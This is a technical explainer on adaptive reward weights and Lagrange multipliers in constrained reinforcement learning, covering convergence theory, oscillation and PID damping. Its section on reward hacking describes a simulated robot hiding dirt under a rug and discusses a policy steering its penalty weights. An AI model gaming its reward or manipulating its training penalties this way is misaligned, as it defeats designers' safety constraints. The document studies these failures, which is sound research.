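# Adaptive reward weights in reinforcement learning and how a policy can exploit them

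## What is adjusted when reward weights adapt during training?

In reinforcement learning, a machine learning system learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. Most tasks need more than one score. For example, a robot should reach its goal quickly and keep clear of people, and a language model should answer correctly and follow a format. Training can maximize only one number, so designers multiply each score by a weight and add the results. The weights can stay fixed, but in many methods a formula recomputes them during training from the learner's results. Such adaptive weights create a feedback loop in which the learner's behaviour changes the weights, which then change its behaviour. It is hard to tell from the outside whether this loop gives the learner something new to exploit, because several ordinary effects look like exploitation.

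The learner's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing what to do. Today it is usually a neural network that turns, for example, sensor readings into motor commands or a prompt into a response. One run of the task is an episode, and J_r(π) is the average total reward, or return, that π collects per episode. Policy-gradient methods raise J_r through many small changes to the network's parameters. OpenAI's teaching page *Vanilla Policy Gradient* explains that each change makes actions that lead to higher return more probable and the others less so. These methods judge an action by its advantage, which is how much more reward follows from it in a given situation than the policy gets there on average.

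### A limit on cost and a price for exceeding it

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps unwanted events out of the reward and counts them in a separate signal, the cost. Its standard formal frame is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP): an environment with states, actions and rewards, plus one or more cost functions, each with a limit d that a person sets. With J_c(π) for the expected cost per episode, the problem is

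maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, presents a suite of simulated robot tasks that use this framework. By default, a step has a cost of 1 if the robot does something unsafe, such as hitting a fragile object, and 0 otherwise. The experiments set a cost limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode, so a policy that acts unsafely in 2.5% of its steps, on average, still satisfies the constraint.

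The commonest way to solve a CMDP turns the limit into a price. One writes the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0,

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier and the bracket is the violation, positive when the policy is over the limit. The method looks for the policy that makes L as large as possible against the λ that makes L as small as possible. Suppose a policy is over the limit. Then a larger λ drags L down without bound, so that policy cannot be the answer. If the policy is under the limit, the bracket is negative, the lowest L comes from λ = 0, and only the reward remains. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, describes λ as a learned price of violating the constraint. Since λd does not depend on the policy, the quantity that training pushes the policy to increase is the penalised reward, J_r − λJ_c.

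In practice nobody solves either half exactly. Primal-dual training alternates: improve the policy a little at the current λ, measure the cost, then move the multiplier by

λ ← max(0, λ + α (J_c − d)),

where α is a step size. The maximum stops λ from turning negative, which would pay the policy for causing harm.

SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a library of safe-learning algorithms, supplies figures for one step. The cost limit is 25, the measured episode cost is 50, the step size is 0.035 and λ starts at 0.001. Plain gradient arithmetic gives

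0.001 + 0.035 × (50 − 25) = 0.876.

If the policy then brought its cost down to 20, each further update would subtract 0.175 from λ, and five updates would bring it back to 0.001. λ is therefore a running total of past violations, but it cannot fall below zero. Once it reaches zero, keeping the cost below its limit does nothing to offset later violations.

SafePO's own code would not produce 0.876, because it passes the gradient through Adam, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients. On the first step, the gradient's size cancels out, so λ moves by about 0.035, to 0.036, whether the violation is 25 or 250. The plain formula's step to 0.876 is 25 times as large. *Lagrange Multiplier*, a documentation page for a second library, OmniSafe, gives the plain formula, but OmniSafe's code lets the user pick any PyTorch optimiser and then clips the result at zero. Any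 argument about how far a given behaviour moves the weight therefore depends on which update rule the code actually runs.

### Dividing by 1 + λ

A large λ has an awkward side effect: it makes the whole gradient large, and the policy lurches. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, therefore divide the objective by 1 + λ. Both libraries do the same with the advantages. Alongside the reward advantage A_r they estimate a cost advantage A_c, which measures how much more cost an action brings than the policy incurs on average in that situation, and they train on

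(A_r − λA_c) / (1 + λ).

Dividing by a positive number does not change which policy is best at a given λ. It does change how hard each signal pulls. With u = λ/(1 + λ), the reward gets weight 1 − u and the cost gets weight u, and the two always add up to 1. In the plain-gradient step above, the cost's share jumps from 0.1% to about 47%, and the reward's share falls from 99.9% to 53%. A rise in λ thus makes unsafe actions more expensive and also slows down learning about the task itself. (With Adam, the cost's share after one step is only about 3.5%.)

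OmniSafe averages the episode cost of the batch it has just collected, updates λ from that average, and then updates the policy, treating λ as a constant. The batch therefore influences the λ applied to it, but no gradient flows from the policy's objective back through λ, so the policy update never credits an action for lowering λ.

### Why anyone lets the weights move

A penalty that stays fixed throughout training may be too small to deter the behavior it punishes. OpenAI's announcement of its robot suite, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough relative to the fine, reckless driving is profitable. In the constrained version, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

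Ray and colleagues note that no one can compute before training which penalty will yield the safety level they want. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too severe. They add that even a penalty that is right at the end of training does not guarantee acceptable behaviour earlier in training. The right value also depends on the scale of the rewards. Stooke and colleagues point out that multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the correct λ ten times larger. *CSPO* (2026) explains that a smooth penalty that applies only above the limit, such as a quadratic one, typically reproduces the constrained problem exactly only as its coefficient goes to infinity, but large coefficients make gradients noisy and policies overly conservative.

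Adaptive multipliers can greatly reduce constraint violations, but they can also greatly reduce return. Ray and colleagues compared PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, with a version that adds an adaptive multiplier, λ, on the 18 constrained tasks in their suite. The multiplier cut the average violation at the end of training to 2.6% of the unconstrained level and the return to 24%. They tuned the settings by hand and ran only three random seeds per task, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but the loss of return is clearly large. A policy trained this way could regain much of that return if it found a way around the penalty.

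A multiplier need not follow the gradient of the Lagrangian. Stooke and colleagues treat the limit as a set point, like the temperature on a thermostat, and λ as the control signal. The standard update is then one simple feedback controller among many, and they replace it with PID control, which also responds to the current violation and to rising cost. This changes how λ is updated, but the target is still the designer's limit d.

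In language-model training, many adaptive weights serve to direct effort to whatever the model has yet to learn, rather than to enforce a limit. In *SAW*, He, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and one for format. Under equal fixed weights, correctness levelled off around steps 25 to 30, and only then did the format reward begin to rise quickly. A reward that has levelled off still adds noise to the updates. They therefore weight each reward in proportion to its standard deviation divided by its mean, computed for each batch, so that a reward on which all responses score alike counts for little. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also addresses objectives that plateau early, but adjusts the weights by other measures of progress, such as whether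 the latest model improves on the best trade-offs found so far.

A multiplier goes up when the policy does badly on the cost, whereas a weight of the kind He and colleagues use goes up when responses in the batch vary a lot relative to their mean, which may or may not mean that the model is doing badly. This weight is also set afresh for each batch, without regard to earlier ones.

### Reward hacking and constraint gaming

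Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal account. It calls a proxy reward, the one used in training, unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected return of the true reward. Almost no proxy meets this condition. If all stochastic policies are allowed, one of the two rewards must be constant, except in trivial cases. Since nearly every reward can be hacked, the possibility of hacking a penalised reward is not specific to adaptive weights.

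A definition based on single updates is more useful here. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) say that an update induces reward hacking if it raises the expected return under the training reward and lowers it under the intended one. With adaptive weights, the policies before and after the update must also be scored at the same λ. Otherwise the penalised reward can rise merely because the penalty got lighter.

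None of this requires a moving weight, as a toy example shows. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated cleaning robot on a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt. A simple sensor counted the cells that did not read as dirty, and the robot could raise the count either by carrying dirt to a bin or by covering it with a rug. Trained on the sensor alone, the robot scored 23 out of 24 and delivered no dirt to the bin. Osei then added a penalty, with a fixed multiplier of 2.0, for covering dirt and for still holding undelivered dirt at the end. The robot stopped using rugs and delivered two of the four patches, with the same sensor score. The penalty was not solely responsible for the improvement, because half of every training batch came from demonstrations of genuine cleaning. In an earlier version,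 where new data overwrote the demonstrations, performance fell back toward that of the robot without the penalty.

Constraint gaming is the analogous failure for costs, in which the policy meets the constraint as measured but defeats its purpose. Suppose Osei's cost had counted only rugs. The robot could then have picked up a patch of dirt and held it until the episode ended, with a clean sensor reading and zero cost, without ever delivering it. The second part of the cost prevents this. Ray and colleagues acknowledge the concern that a designer can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward function, so that constraints merely move the problem. They answer that people can learn cost functions from human data too, and they conjecture that a rule like "do not strike a human" will carry over between tasks better than a reward does. That may well be right, but it is a reason to separate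 rewards from costs and offers no protection once the cost is wrong.

### Four effects that look alike

When an adaptive weight misbehaves, at least four different things may be going on.

- Oscillation: the multiplier reacts to cost with a delay, so the policy overshoots the limit, the penalty builds up, the policy retreats, and the cycle starts again.
- Averaging: the constraint limits an expected value, and a policy can respect it with many harmless episodes and a few terrible ones.
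- A faulty cost signal: the number that drives the weight misses some of the harm, and the policy profits from whatever goes uncounted.
- Steering the weights: training favours some behaviour because of its effect on later weights, although it earns nothing extra at the present ones.

Steering differs from the other effects because it requires an incentive that extends beyond the current update. A learner that increases the penalised reward at the current λ, without considering future values of λ, has no reason to steer. It can still oscillate, cause rare disasters that an average conceals, and exploit a blind spot in the cost.

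The test is necessary because the curves alone can't distinguish between two explanations. In the SafePO figures, a policy keeps its cost at 20 for five updates, λ falls from 0.876 to 0.001, and the cost then rises sharply while violations carry little penalty. The policy could be sacrificing reward now to get a lighter penalty later, or it could equally be oscillating, with each update making a locally sensible change without any planning ahead.

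*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance, and revealed if a learner with enough capacity and experience would come to act on it. A myopic algorithm, one that optimises only for the near term, can hide an incentive that is present. OmniSafe's training loop looks like such a case, since λ enters each policy update as a plain number. But the absence of steering in a run is weak evidence that the incentive is hidden, because limited capacity, too little training or chance can also keep a learner from acting on a revealed incentive. The paper therefore tests for incentives in extremely simple environments, where a learner can be expected to pursue any revealed incentive.

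## What do the convergence theorems promise, and for which policy?

The theorems about primal-dual training give stronger guarantees for the multiplier λ than for the policy. Under mild conditions, a correct value of λ exists and training can find it. But that value may not be enough to identify a good policy, and the best-known guarantees apply to an average over all the policies produced during training, while people usually deploy the last one.

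### Strong duality

The Lagrangian can be optimised in either order. If the policy comes first and λ responds, any violation costs an unlimited amount, so the result is the best return available within the limit. Call it P\*. If λ comes first and the policy responds, the result is the dual function

D(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ),

and its lowest value over λ ≥ 0 is D\*. For a policy within the limit, the penalty term is never negative, so D\* cannot be smaller than P\*. The difference between them is the duality gap. With a positive gap, even the best λ overstates what a policy can earn within the limit.

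Paternain, Chamon and colleagues proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) that CMDPs have no duality gap, a property called strong duality. The proof assumes bounded rewards and Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy to keep its cost strictly below the limit. Return and cost are non-convex functions of the policy, so the result is not obvious. The proof therefore describes a policy by its occupancy measure, meaning how often it visits each situation and takes each action there. Return and cost are linear in these frequencies, and for any two policies there is a third whose frequencies are exactly the average of theirs. A CMDP can therefore be written as a linear problem in these frequencies.

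Slater's condition also caps the price. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, show that if some safe policy stays below the limit by a margin ξ, then

λ\* ≤ (best return within the limit − return of the safe policy) / ξ.

If policies can barely meet the limit, ξ is tiny and the right λ may be very large. Strong duality can also fail outside the standard setting. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive duality gap when the transition probabilities are uncertain.

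Strong duality means that P\* equals D\*. It doesn't establish how far policies exceed the limit during training, or which policy to keep at the end. Paternain and colleagues also analyse a training procedure called dual descent, in which a reinforcement-learning algorithm nearly solves the penalised problem before each update of λ. Their theorem bounds the dual function at the final λ, but it doesn't guarantee that the policy at that point respects the limit.

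### Two policies and one limit

A small example with only two policies shows the difficulty. Policy A earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 2, policy B earns 0 and costs 0, and the cost limit is 1. A learner may also mix them by tossing a weighted coin before each episode.

If the coin picks A with probability p, the expected reward is p and the expected cost is 2p. The limit requires p ≤ 1/2, so the best choice is the even mixture, with a reward of 1/2 and a cost of exactly 1.

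For the multiplier, the Lagrangian is 1 − λ for A and λ for B. The dual function is the larger of the two. It is lowest at λ\* = 1/2, where it equals 1/2, so the gap is zero, as the theorem requires. (B is safe by a margin of 1, and the bound on λ\* gives (1/2 − 0)/1 = 1/2, which here is exact.)

At λ\*, the penalised reward is 1 − ½ × 2 = 0 for A and also 0 for B, so every mixture of the two scores 0 as well. A learner that maximises the penalised reward at λ\* therefore has no reason to prefer the even mixture to A, even though A reaches twice the limit. A is the unique best response at any lower λ and B is at any higher λ, so no fixed λ singles out the optimum.

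When λ adapts, the learner picks the best policy at the current λ in each round, and λ then changes by 0.2 times the violation.

| Round | λ | Best policy | Violation | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | A | +1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | A | +1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | A | +1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.6 | B | −1 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.4 | A | +1 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.6 | B | −1 | 0.4 |

From round 3 on, the learner alternates between A and B forever. Half of these policies violate the limit and the other half earn nothing. A smaller step size narrows the swing in λ, but the best response is still A on one side of 1/2 and B on the other. The learner oscillates without steering λ, since each choice in the table is the best one at that round's λ.

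In CMDPs, different policies often tie for best at the optimal multiplier λ\*. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives the general reason. With λ fixed, the penalised problem is an ordinary unconstrained one, which always has an optimal policy that never randomises. But a constrained problem often has only randomised solutions, and each of them must also be optimal for the penalised problem at λ\*, so in these cases at least one randomised and one non-randomised policy tie.

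Their example is a patrolling agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. At the right multipliers, every policy gets the same score. At almost any others, the best policy is to stay in one region permanently or to visit the base as often as the rules allow. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) use the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that one can find λ\*, combine the reward and cost into a single reward, and solve the resulting problem as usual. They note an exception when the limits are so strict or so loose that either the cost or the reward dominates. The problem also disappears if only one policy is optimal at λ\*.

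### Guarantees for the average policy

Ding and colleagues study a primal-dual method built on the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of an update by how much the action probabilities change, not by how much the parameters do. They prove that after T updates the shortfall in reward and the violation are both at most of order 1/√T. Both quantities are averages over the T policies. With g_t for the violation in round t, the theorem bounds

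max(0, (g_1 + g_2 + … + g_T) / T).

The averaging takes place before the maximum, so negative violations count in full.

This average shrinks because of how the multiplier is updated. Each update adds at least αg_t to λ, since clipping at zero can only raise λ. So if λ starts at zero, the sum of the violations is at most the final λ divided by α. As long as λ stays bounded, the sum does too, and the average goes to zero. After 1,000 rounds of the two-policy example, the learner has played A 501 times and B 499 times. The violations add up to 2, an average of 0.002 per round, and the average reward is 0.501, slightly better than the optimum.

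In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) call this offsetting error cancellation, because slack in one episode cancels a violation in another. They distinguish two ways to measure violations over K episodes. Weak regret adds up the violations with their signs, while strong regret adds up only the positive ones. In the example, weak regret after 1,000 rounds is 2 and strong regret is 501. A guarantee that weak regret grows more slowly than K therefore still allows a learner to break the limit in every second episode. They point out that when a car learns on a real road, driving too carefully after a crash does not make up for the crash.

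When training takes place in a simulator, constraint violations during training may hurt nobody, and the average guarantee applies to a policy that someone could deploy. This mixture policy stores every policy from training and draws one at random for each episode. Its expected cost approximately meets the limit. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) object in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that storing all the policies takes a great deal of memory, and that the constraint holds only in expectation over the draw, so the policy drawn may violate it badly.

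Averaging the parameters of the stored networks into one network would save memory, but Moskovitz and colleagues report that it does not work for deep networks. The theorem concerns an average of behaviours, and a network with averaged parameters can behave like none of the networks that went into it. In practice people keep the last policy, which an average-iterate theorem does not cover. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker with a cap on its height. The learning curves looked stable when averaged over several runs, but in a single run the walker switched between walking normally and lying on the ground, so the behaviour of the last policy depends on when training stops.

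### The multiplier must move more slowly than the policy

An older line of theory does deal with the policy that training ends with. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, update both the policy and λ at every step but with different step sizes, η_θ(k) for the policy and η_λ(k) for the multiplier at step k. Their theorem requires that

- each sequence of step sizes add up to infinity, so that training never stalls early,
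- the squares of the step sizes have a finite sum, so that noise averages out,
- the ratio η_λ(k)/η_θ(k) go to zero.

For instance, η_θ(k) = k^(−0.6) and η_λ(k) = k^(−0.9) meet all three conditions. Because the ratio η_λ(k)/η_θ(k) shrinks, λ is nearly constant while the policy learns, so the policy nearly finishes adapting before λ changes much. *A policy gradient approach for Finite Horizon Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) imposes similar conditions on three step-size schedules. Constant step sizes, which are common in software libraries, do not satisfy these conditions, however small the ratio.

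In a run by Calvo-Fullana and colleagues on the patrol problem, the policy lagged even though its step size was ten times the multiplier's. One multiplier crossed its critical value after about 382,000 rollouts, but the policy didn't switch until about 390,000. In the meantime, λ kept growing and the agent kept neglecting the region it was supposed to visit.

Under these conditions, Tessler and colleagues prove that the policy and λ converge to a fixed point, which may be only a local optimum. This point satisfies the cost limit only under the further assumption that every local minimum of the cost lies within the limit. This assumption means that a learner that only reduced cost could never get stuck above the limit.

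In the two-policy example, the policy does not converge even if the multiplier changes very slowly. The standard two-timescale argument assumes that, for each fixed λ, the policy settles at a point that moves smoothly as λ changes. Here that point jumps from "always A" to "always B" as λ passes 1/2. As the multiplier's updates get slower, λ approaches 1/2, but the policy keeps swinging between the two extremes. Making the last policy converge requires changing the updates or the objective.

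### Optimistic updates

Let p again be the probability of A. The Lagrangian of the example then works out to

L = 1/2 − 2 (p − 1/2)(λ − 1/2).

The solution is the point where p and λ are both 1/2. Training changes p to raise L and changes λ to lower L, and the combined change is always at right angles to the direction of the solution. With simultaneous updates of step size 0.1, the distance from the solution therefore grows by about 2% per update until p reaches 0 or 1.

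Moskovitz and colleagues replace each gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. This amounts to guessing the next gradient, and theorists call such updates optimistic. The extra term bends the path inwards. In the example, with the same step size, the distance shrinks by about 2% per update, so the policy itself approaches the even mixture.

Moskovitz and colleagues prove that changing only the multiplier's update, which would leave the reinforcement-learning code alone, does not guarantee convergence, because some problems of this type do not converge with one optimistic and one ordinary player. They also prove that the last policy converges when both players are optimistic and the objective is convex in one variable and concave in the other. The Lagrangian of a CMDP has this form in terms of occupancy measures, but training a neural network updates its parameters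 instead. Müller and colleagues remark that the theorem covers a hypothetical algorithm whose updates nobody can carry out efficiently, and Lu, Lin and colleagues list its rate of convergence as unspecified.

### Regularisation

Other authors make small changes to the objective so that it has a unique solution that attracts the updates. In their 2024 paper, Müller and colleagues use

L_τ(π, λ) = L(π, λ) + τ (H(π) + λ²/2),

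where H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, and τ is a small positive number. The entropy term rewards randomising, which breaks ties in favour of mixtures. The other term makes the multiplier leak. With step size η, its update becomes

λ ← (1 − ητ) λ + η × violation,

kept between zero and a fixed maximum. The multiplier thus gradually forgets old violations.

The leak introduces a bias. If λ settles strictly between its bounds, the leak must balance the inflow, so a violation of τλ remains. In the two-policy example with τ = 0.1, the updates settle where A has a probability of about 52.5% and λ is about 0.495. The cost is then about 1.05, or 5% over the limit. A smaller τ reduces this excess but also weakens the pull towards the solution. The proof therefore uses a smaller τ when the desired accuracy is higher, and adjusts the step size and the maximum of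 λ accordingly.

With this regularised method, strong regret grows at most in proportion to K^0.93, for both reward and constraints. This was the first such result for an efficient primal-dual algorithm, and it means that the share of episodes with a violation above any given size goes to zero. The bound shrinks extremely slowly, however, and halving it for the average violation takes roughly 20,000 times as many episodes. In simulations on small random problems, the regularised method did much better than its bound, while the ordinary method kept violating the constraint. Changing the ordinary method's learning rate changed the speed of its oscillations but not their size. No method can be safe in every episode here without further assumptions, because a learner that starts with no knowledge of the environment can't tell that an action is unsafe until it tries it.

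*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, achieves a strong regret of order √K, which is far better. It uses an augmented Lagrangian, which adds a quadratic penalty to the linear one. The learner must start with a policy known to be strictly safe and must know by what margin. Each policy update also takes more computation, because the penalised problem is no longer an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem.

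*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues, 2025) regularises only the multiplier, λ. With a regularisation strength of ω, the best λ for a given policy has a closed form: the violation divided by ω, or zero if there is no violation. Substituting this into the objective leaves the return minus a quadratic penalty, the squared violation divided by 2ω, so the method is exact only as ω goes to zero. In return, the guarantee for the last policy extends to continuous states and actions and to several constraints at once. The guarantee assumes gradient domination, meaning that a policy far from optimal always has a sizeable gradient, so training cannot stall at a bad policy.

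The 2026 analysis by Lu, Lin and colleagues starts from dual descent and adds entropy to the policy's objective, so that each λ has a single best policy, which changes smoothly with λ. In the two-policy example with τ = 0.1, raising λ from 0.45 to 0.55 gradually lowers the optimal probability of A from 73% to 27%. Without entropy, it jumps from 100% to 0%. The dual function also becomes smooth, and gradient descent finds its minimum. Training a policy against the final λ then gives a definite answer, because policies no longer tie for best.

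Dual descent takes a lot of computation because each update of λ requires a nearly complete round of policy training. Lu, Lin and colleagues show that a single policy update can replace that round. A small change in λ changes the best policy only slightly, so a learner that starts from its previous policy can keep up. Their result quantifies the old requirement that the multiplier change slowly. For a final error of ε, their basic version uses a multiplier step of order ε⁴.

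With a good starting policy, the bound improves to about 1/ε^3.5 policy-gradient evaluations, compared with 1/ε^10 for the last-iterate theorem in Müller and colleagues' 2024 paper, which covers episodes of fixed length. Ignoring constants, a tenfold gain in accuracy multiplies the number of evaluations by about 3,200 in the newer bound and by ten billion in the older one. Lu, Lin and colleagues also drop the assumption, common in earlier work, that every state has some chance of being the starting state.

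### Which assumptions fail for deep networks

Most of these theorems assume that the policy is a table with a separate entry for the probability of each action in each state. A table can represent any policy, including any mixture. Paternain and colleagues extend strong duality to networks that can approximate every policy to within an error ε. They show that the dual value then falls short of the optimum by at most an amount proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, which sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. At γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the approximation error by 100. They concede that most networks in common use are not flexible enough to meet this condition. A typical controller outputs the mean, and sometimes the width, of a bell curve over actions. If A means swerving hard left and B means swerving hard right, no single bell curve gives half of its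 probability to each, and a curve centred between them mostly produces driving straight ahead.

Dual descent also assumes that the learner comes within a fixed distance of the best policy at every λ, which policy-gradient training of a deep network does not guarantee. In a gridworld with a safe and an unsafe bridge, Paternain and colleagues found that the duality gap effectively vanished when they solved the penalised problem exactly. When they took only one policy-gradient step per update of λ, the gap shrank more slowly and came close to zero without reaching it. The agent learned to take the safe bridge in both cases. With a very coarse representation of the states, however, it could not learn a successful policy.

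Gradient domination is similarly hard to guarantee in a deep network, where training can stall on a plateau far from the best policy. Lu, Lin and colleagues extend their result beyond tables only to log-linear policies, which score actions by a weighted sum of fixed features, and leave general function approximation to future work. Even for log-linear policies, a final error of ε requires features that fit the action values to within an error of order ε⁴.

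Tessler and colleagues require that reducing the cost never gets stuck above the limit, which is plausible for some costs. For example, a robot that must limit its average motor torque can always apply none. They tested their method with neural networks on six simulated robots, with a torque limit of 25%. Three ended slightly above the limit, the worst at 26.7%, and one ended far below it, at 15.2%.

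## Why do the weight and the policy oscillate, and what damps them?

The learner in the two-policy example oscillates because its best response jumps from one policy to the other, but a policy that changes smoothly can oscillate too. The weight λ rises as long as the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is falling fast, so the penalty is largest when the cost reaches the limit, when it should already be falling.

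### The equation of a mass on a spring

John Platt and Alan Barr analysed this kind of feedback in 1988, for neural networks that had to satisfy constraints, and Stooke and colleagues carried their analysis over to reinforcement learning. The simplest case has a single policy parameter. Let x be its distance from the best value within the limit, and y the distance of λ from λ\*. Suppose that the return has curvature a around its peak and that the cost rises in a straight line with slope c, so that the violation is cx. With η for the policy's step size, α for the multiplier's, and a dot for the rate of change per update, training follows

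ẋ = −η(ax + cy)

ẏ = αcx.

Differentiating the first equation gives ẍ = −η(aẋ + cẏ). Putting αcx in place of ẏ eliminates the multiplier:

ẍ + ηa ẋ + ηαc² x = 0.

A mass on a spring with friction obeys the same equation. The last term comes from the multiplier and acts as the spring, pulling x back towards zero. The middle term comes from the curvature of the return and acts as friction. In the two-policy example, the return is a straight line in p, so a is zero. Without friction, plain updates circle the solution and never approach it. With many parameters, the friction becomes a matrix equal to the curvature of the objective plus λ times the curvature of the cost. Platt and Barr showed that training converges to a point that satisfies the constraint if this matrix is positive definite, meaning that it resists motion in every direction.

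Finite steps weaken the damping because each update uses slightly outdated values. Baelde (2026), in *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs*, shows that the remaining damping is about η(a − αc²). If αc² is larger than a, the oscillations grow.

The second equation also explains the delay. Apart from the clip at zero, λ is a running sum of violations. If the cost follows a sine wave, its running sum does too, a quarter of a cycle (90 degrees) behind. λ rises fastest when the cost is highest, and it peaks when the cost has just fallen back to the limit. When Stooke and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to press buttons with a cost limit of 200, the cost and λ oscillated a quarter of a cycle apart throughout training. Control engineers recognize this pattern as a sign of a badly tuned integral controller, which responds only to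 accumulated error.

### Step sizes in common libraries

How quickly the swings die out depends on the damping ratio ζ, which is the friction divided by the smallest amount that would prevent oscillation altogether. In the one-parameter model,

ζ = a / (2c√r), where r = α/η

is the ratio of the multiplier's step size to the policy's. If a and c are both 1, this is 1/(2√r). The table shows what the model then does if x starts away from its target and at rest.

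| r | ζ | Overshoot to the other side | Error left after one full cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | none | no cycle |
| 1 | 0.5 | 16% | 3% |
| 117 | 0.046 | 86% | 75% |

The two-timescale theorems require the multiplier to move more slowly than the policy, so that r is far below 1. Baelde checked the default step sizes in three widely used code libraries in August 2026 and found that they make the multiplier move faster than the policy.

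| Library | Policy step | Multiplier step | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 167 |
| OmniSafe | 0.0003 | 0.035 | 117 |
| SafePO | 0.0003 | 0.035 | 117 |

Developers have a practical reason for this choice, since a slow multiplier leaves a constraint violated for a long time. The ratios are upper bounds, because each library updates λ once per batch of experience but takes many policy steps on the same batch. With 40 policy steps per batch, a nominal ratio of 117 would fall to about 3, and ζ would rise to 0.29. Optimisers such as Adam also rescale the steps, and nobody knows a and c for a deep network. Judging by the table of defaults, common settings probably fall on the oscillating side, but the table does not give the damping of any particular run.

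### Proportional and derivative terms

Stooke and colleagues add friction by changing the multiplier's update. Their rule has three parts:

λ = max(0, K_P × violation + K_I × running sum of violations + K_D × latest rise in cost).

With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the ordinary multiplier. The proportional term, K_P, responds to the current violation. A made-up run with a cost limit of 25, K_I = 0.035 and K_P = 0.1 shows the difference this term makes as the cost falls.

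| Cost | Violation | Running sum | λ, integral term only | λ with proportional term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | +25 | 25 | 0.88 | 3.38 |
| 40 | +15 | 40 | 1.40 | 2.90 |
| 30 | +5 | 45 | 1.58 | 2.08 |
| 20 | −5 | 40 | 1.40 | 0.90 |

With the integral term alone, λ is still rising when the cost has almost reached the limit. The proportional term makes λ high at the start and lets it decrease as the cost falls. In the spring equation, adding β times the violation to λ changes the second line to ẏ = αcx + βcẋ, and the friction grows from ηa to η(a + βc²). When a = c = 1, setting β = 1 doubles the damping ratio. At r = 100, β would have to be 19 to stop the oscillation completely.

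The proportional term damps the oscillation even where the return has no curvature, as in the two-policy example, where adjusting step sizes alone would not. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) reaches a similar result for quadratic problems with equality constraints. In those problems, changing the proportional gain can move the system from divergence through oscillation to smooth convergence, and plain gradient updates may be unable to match the fastest convergence possible without oscillation.

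Adding a quadratic penalty to the objective has much the same effect. *SPPID* (2026) shows that PID control of the multipliers amounts to following the gradients of an augmented Lagrangian, with the proportional term supplying the quadratic part. Stooke and colleagues prefer to put the proportional term in the multiplier. A quadratic penalty adds a term from the constraint's curvature, which can work against the damping.

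The derivative term, K_D, raises λ when the cost is rising, even if it is still under the limit. In the spring equation, the term acts like extra mass, which slows x down but slightly lowers the damping ratio, and Stooke and colleagues warn that it can cause instability. Their algorithm counts only rises in cost, so the term never lowers λ, which would speed up a return to higher cost. Because cost estimates are noisy, the algorithm also smooths both new terms and measures the rise over 15 iterations.

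The experiments used Safety Gym, with PPO as the underlying algorithm. With the integral term alone, the cost oscillated or overshot in most of the tasks. One task, in which a four-legged robot had to reach a goal among hazards with a cost limit of 50, was tested over a wide range of the integral gain K_I, with four runs per setting. At values of K_I above 0.0001, a proportional gain K_P of 0.25 or 1 reduced most of the oscillation to the level of the noise, and returns stayed fairly high as long as K_I was below 0.1. In all four tasks studied in detail, the proportional term also reduced the total amount by which cost exceeded the limit during training, again for K_I below 0.1.

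A large K_I on its own also removed the cost oscillations but lowered the return. At K_I = 0.1, the share of the cost in the objective, λ/(1 + λ), jumped between its extremes from one iteration to the next. With a moderate K_I and a proportional term, the share stayed fairly steady and the robot could keep learning its task. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in the button-pressing task and made the cost approach its limit more gradually.

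All three gains have to grow with the scale of the rewards, just as λ\* does. To avoid retuning them, Stooke and colleagues rescale the cost gradient to the length of the reward gradient. With this change, multiplying the rewards by 0.1 or 10 hardly changed the learning curves in a simple navigation task.

### Resonance in a changing environment

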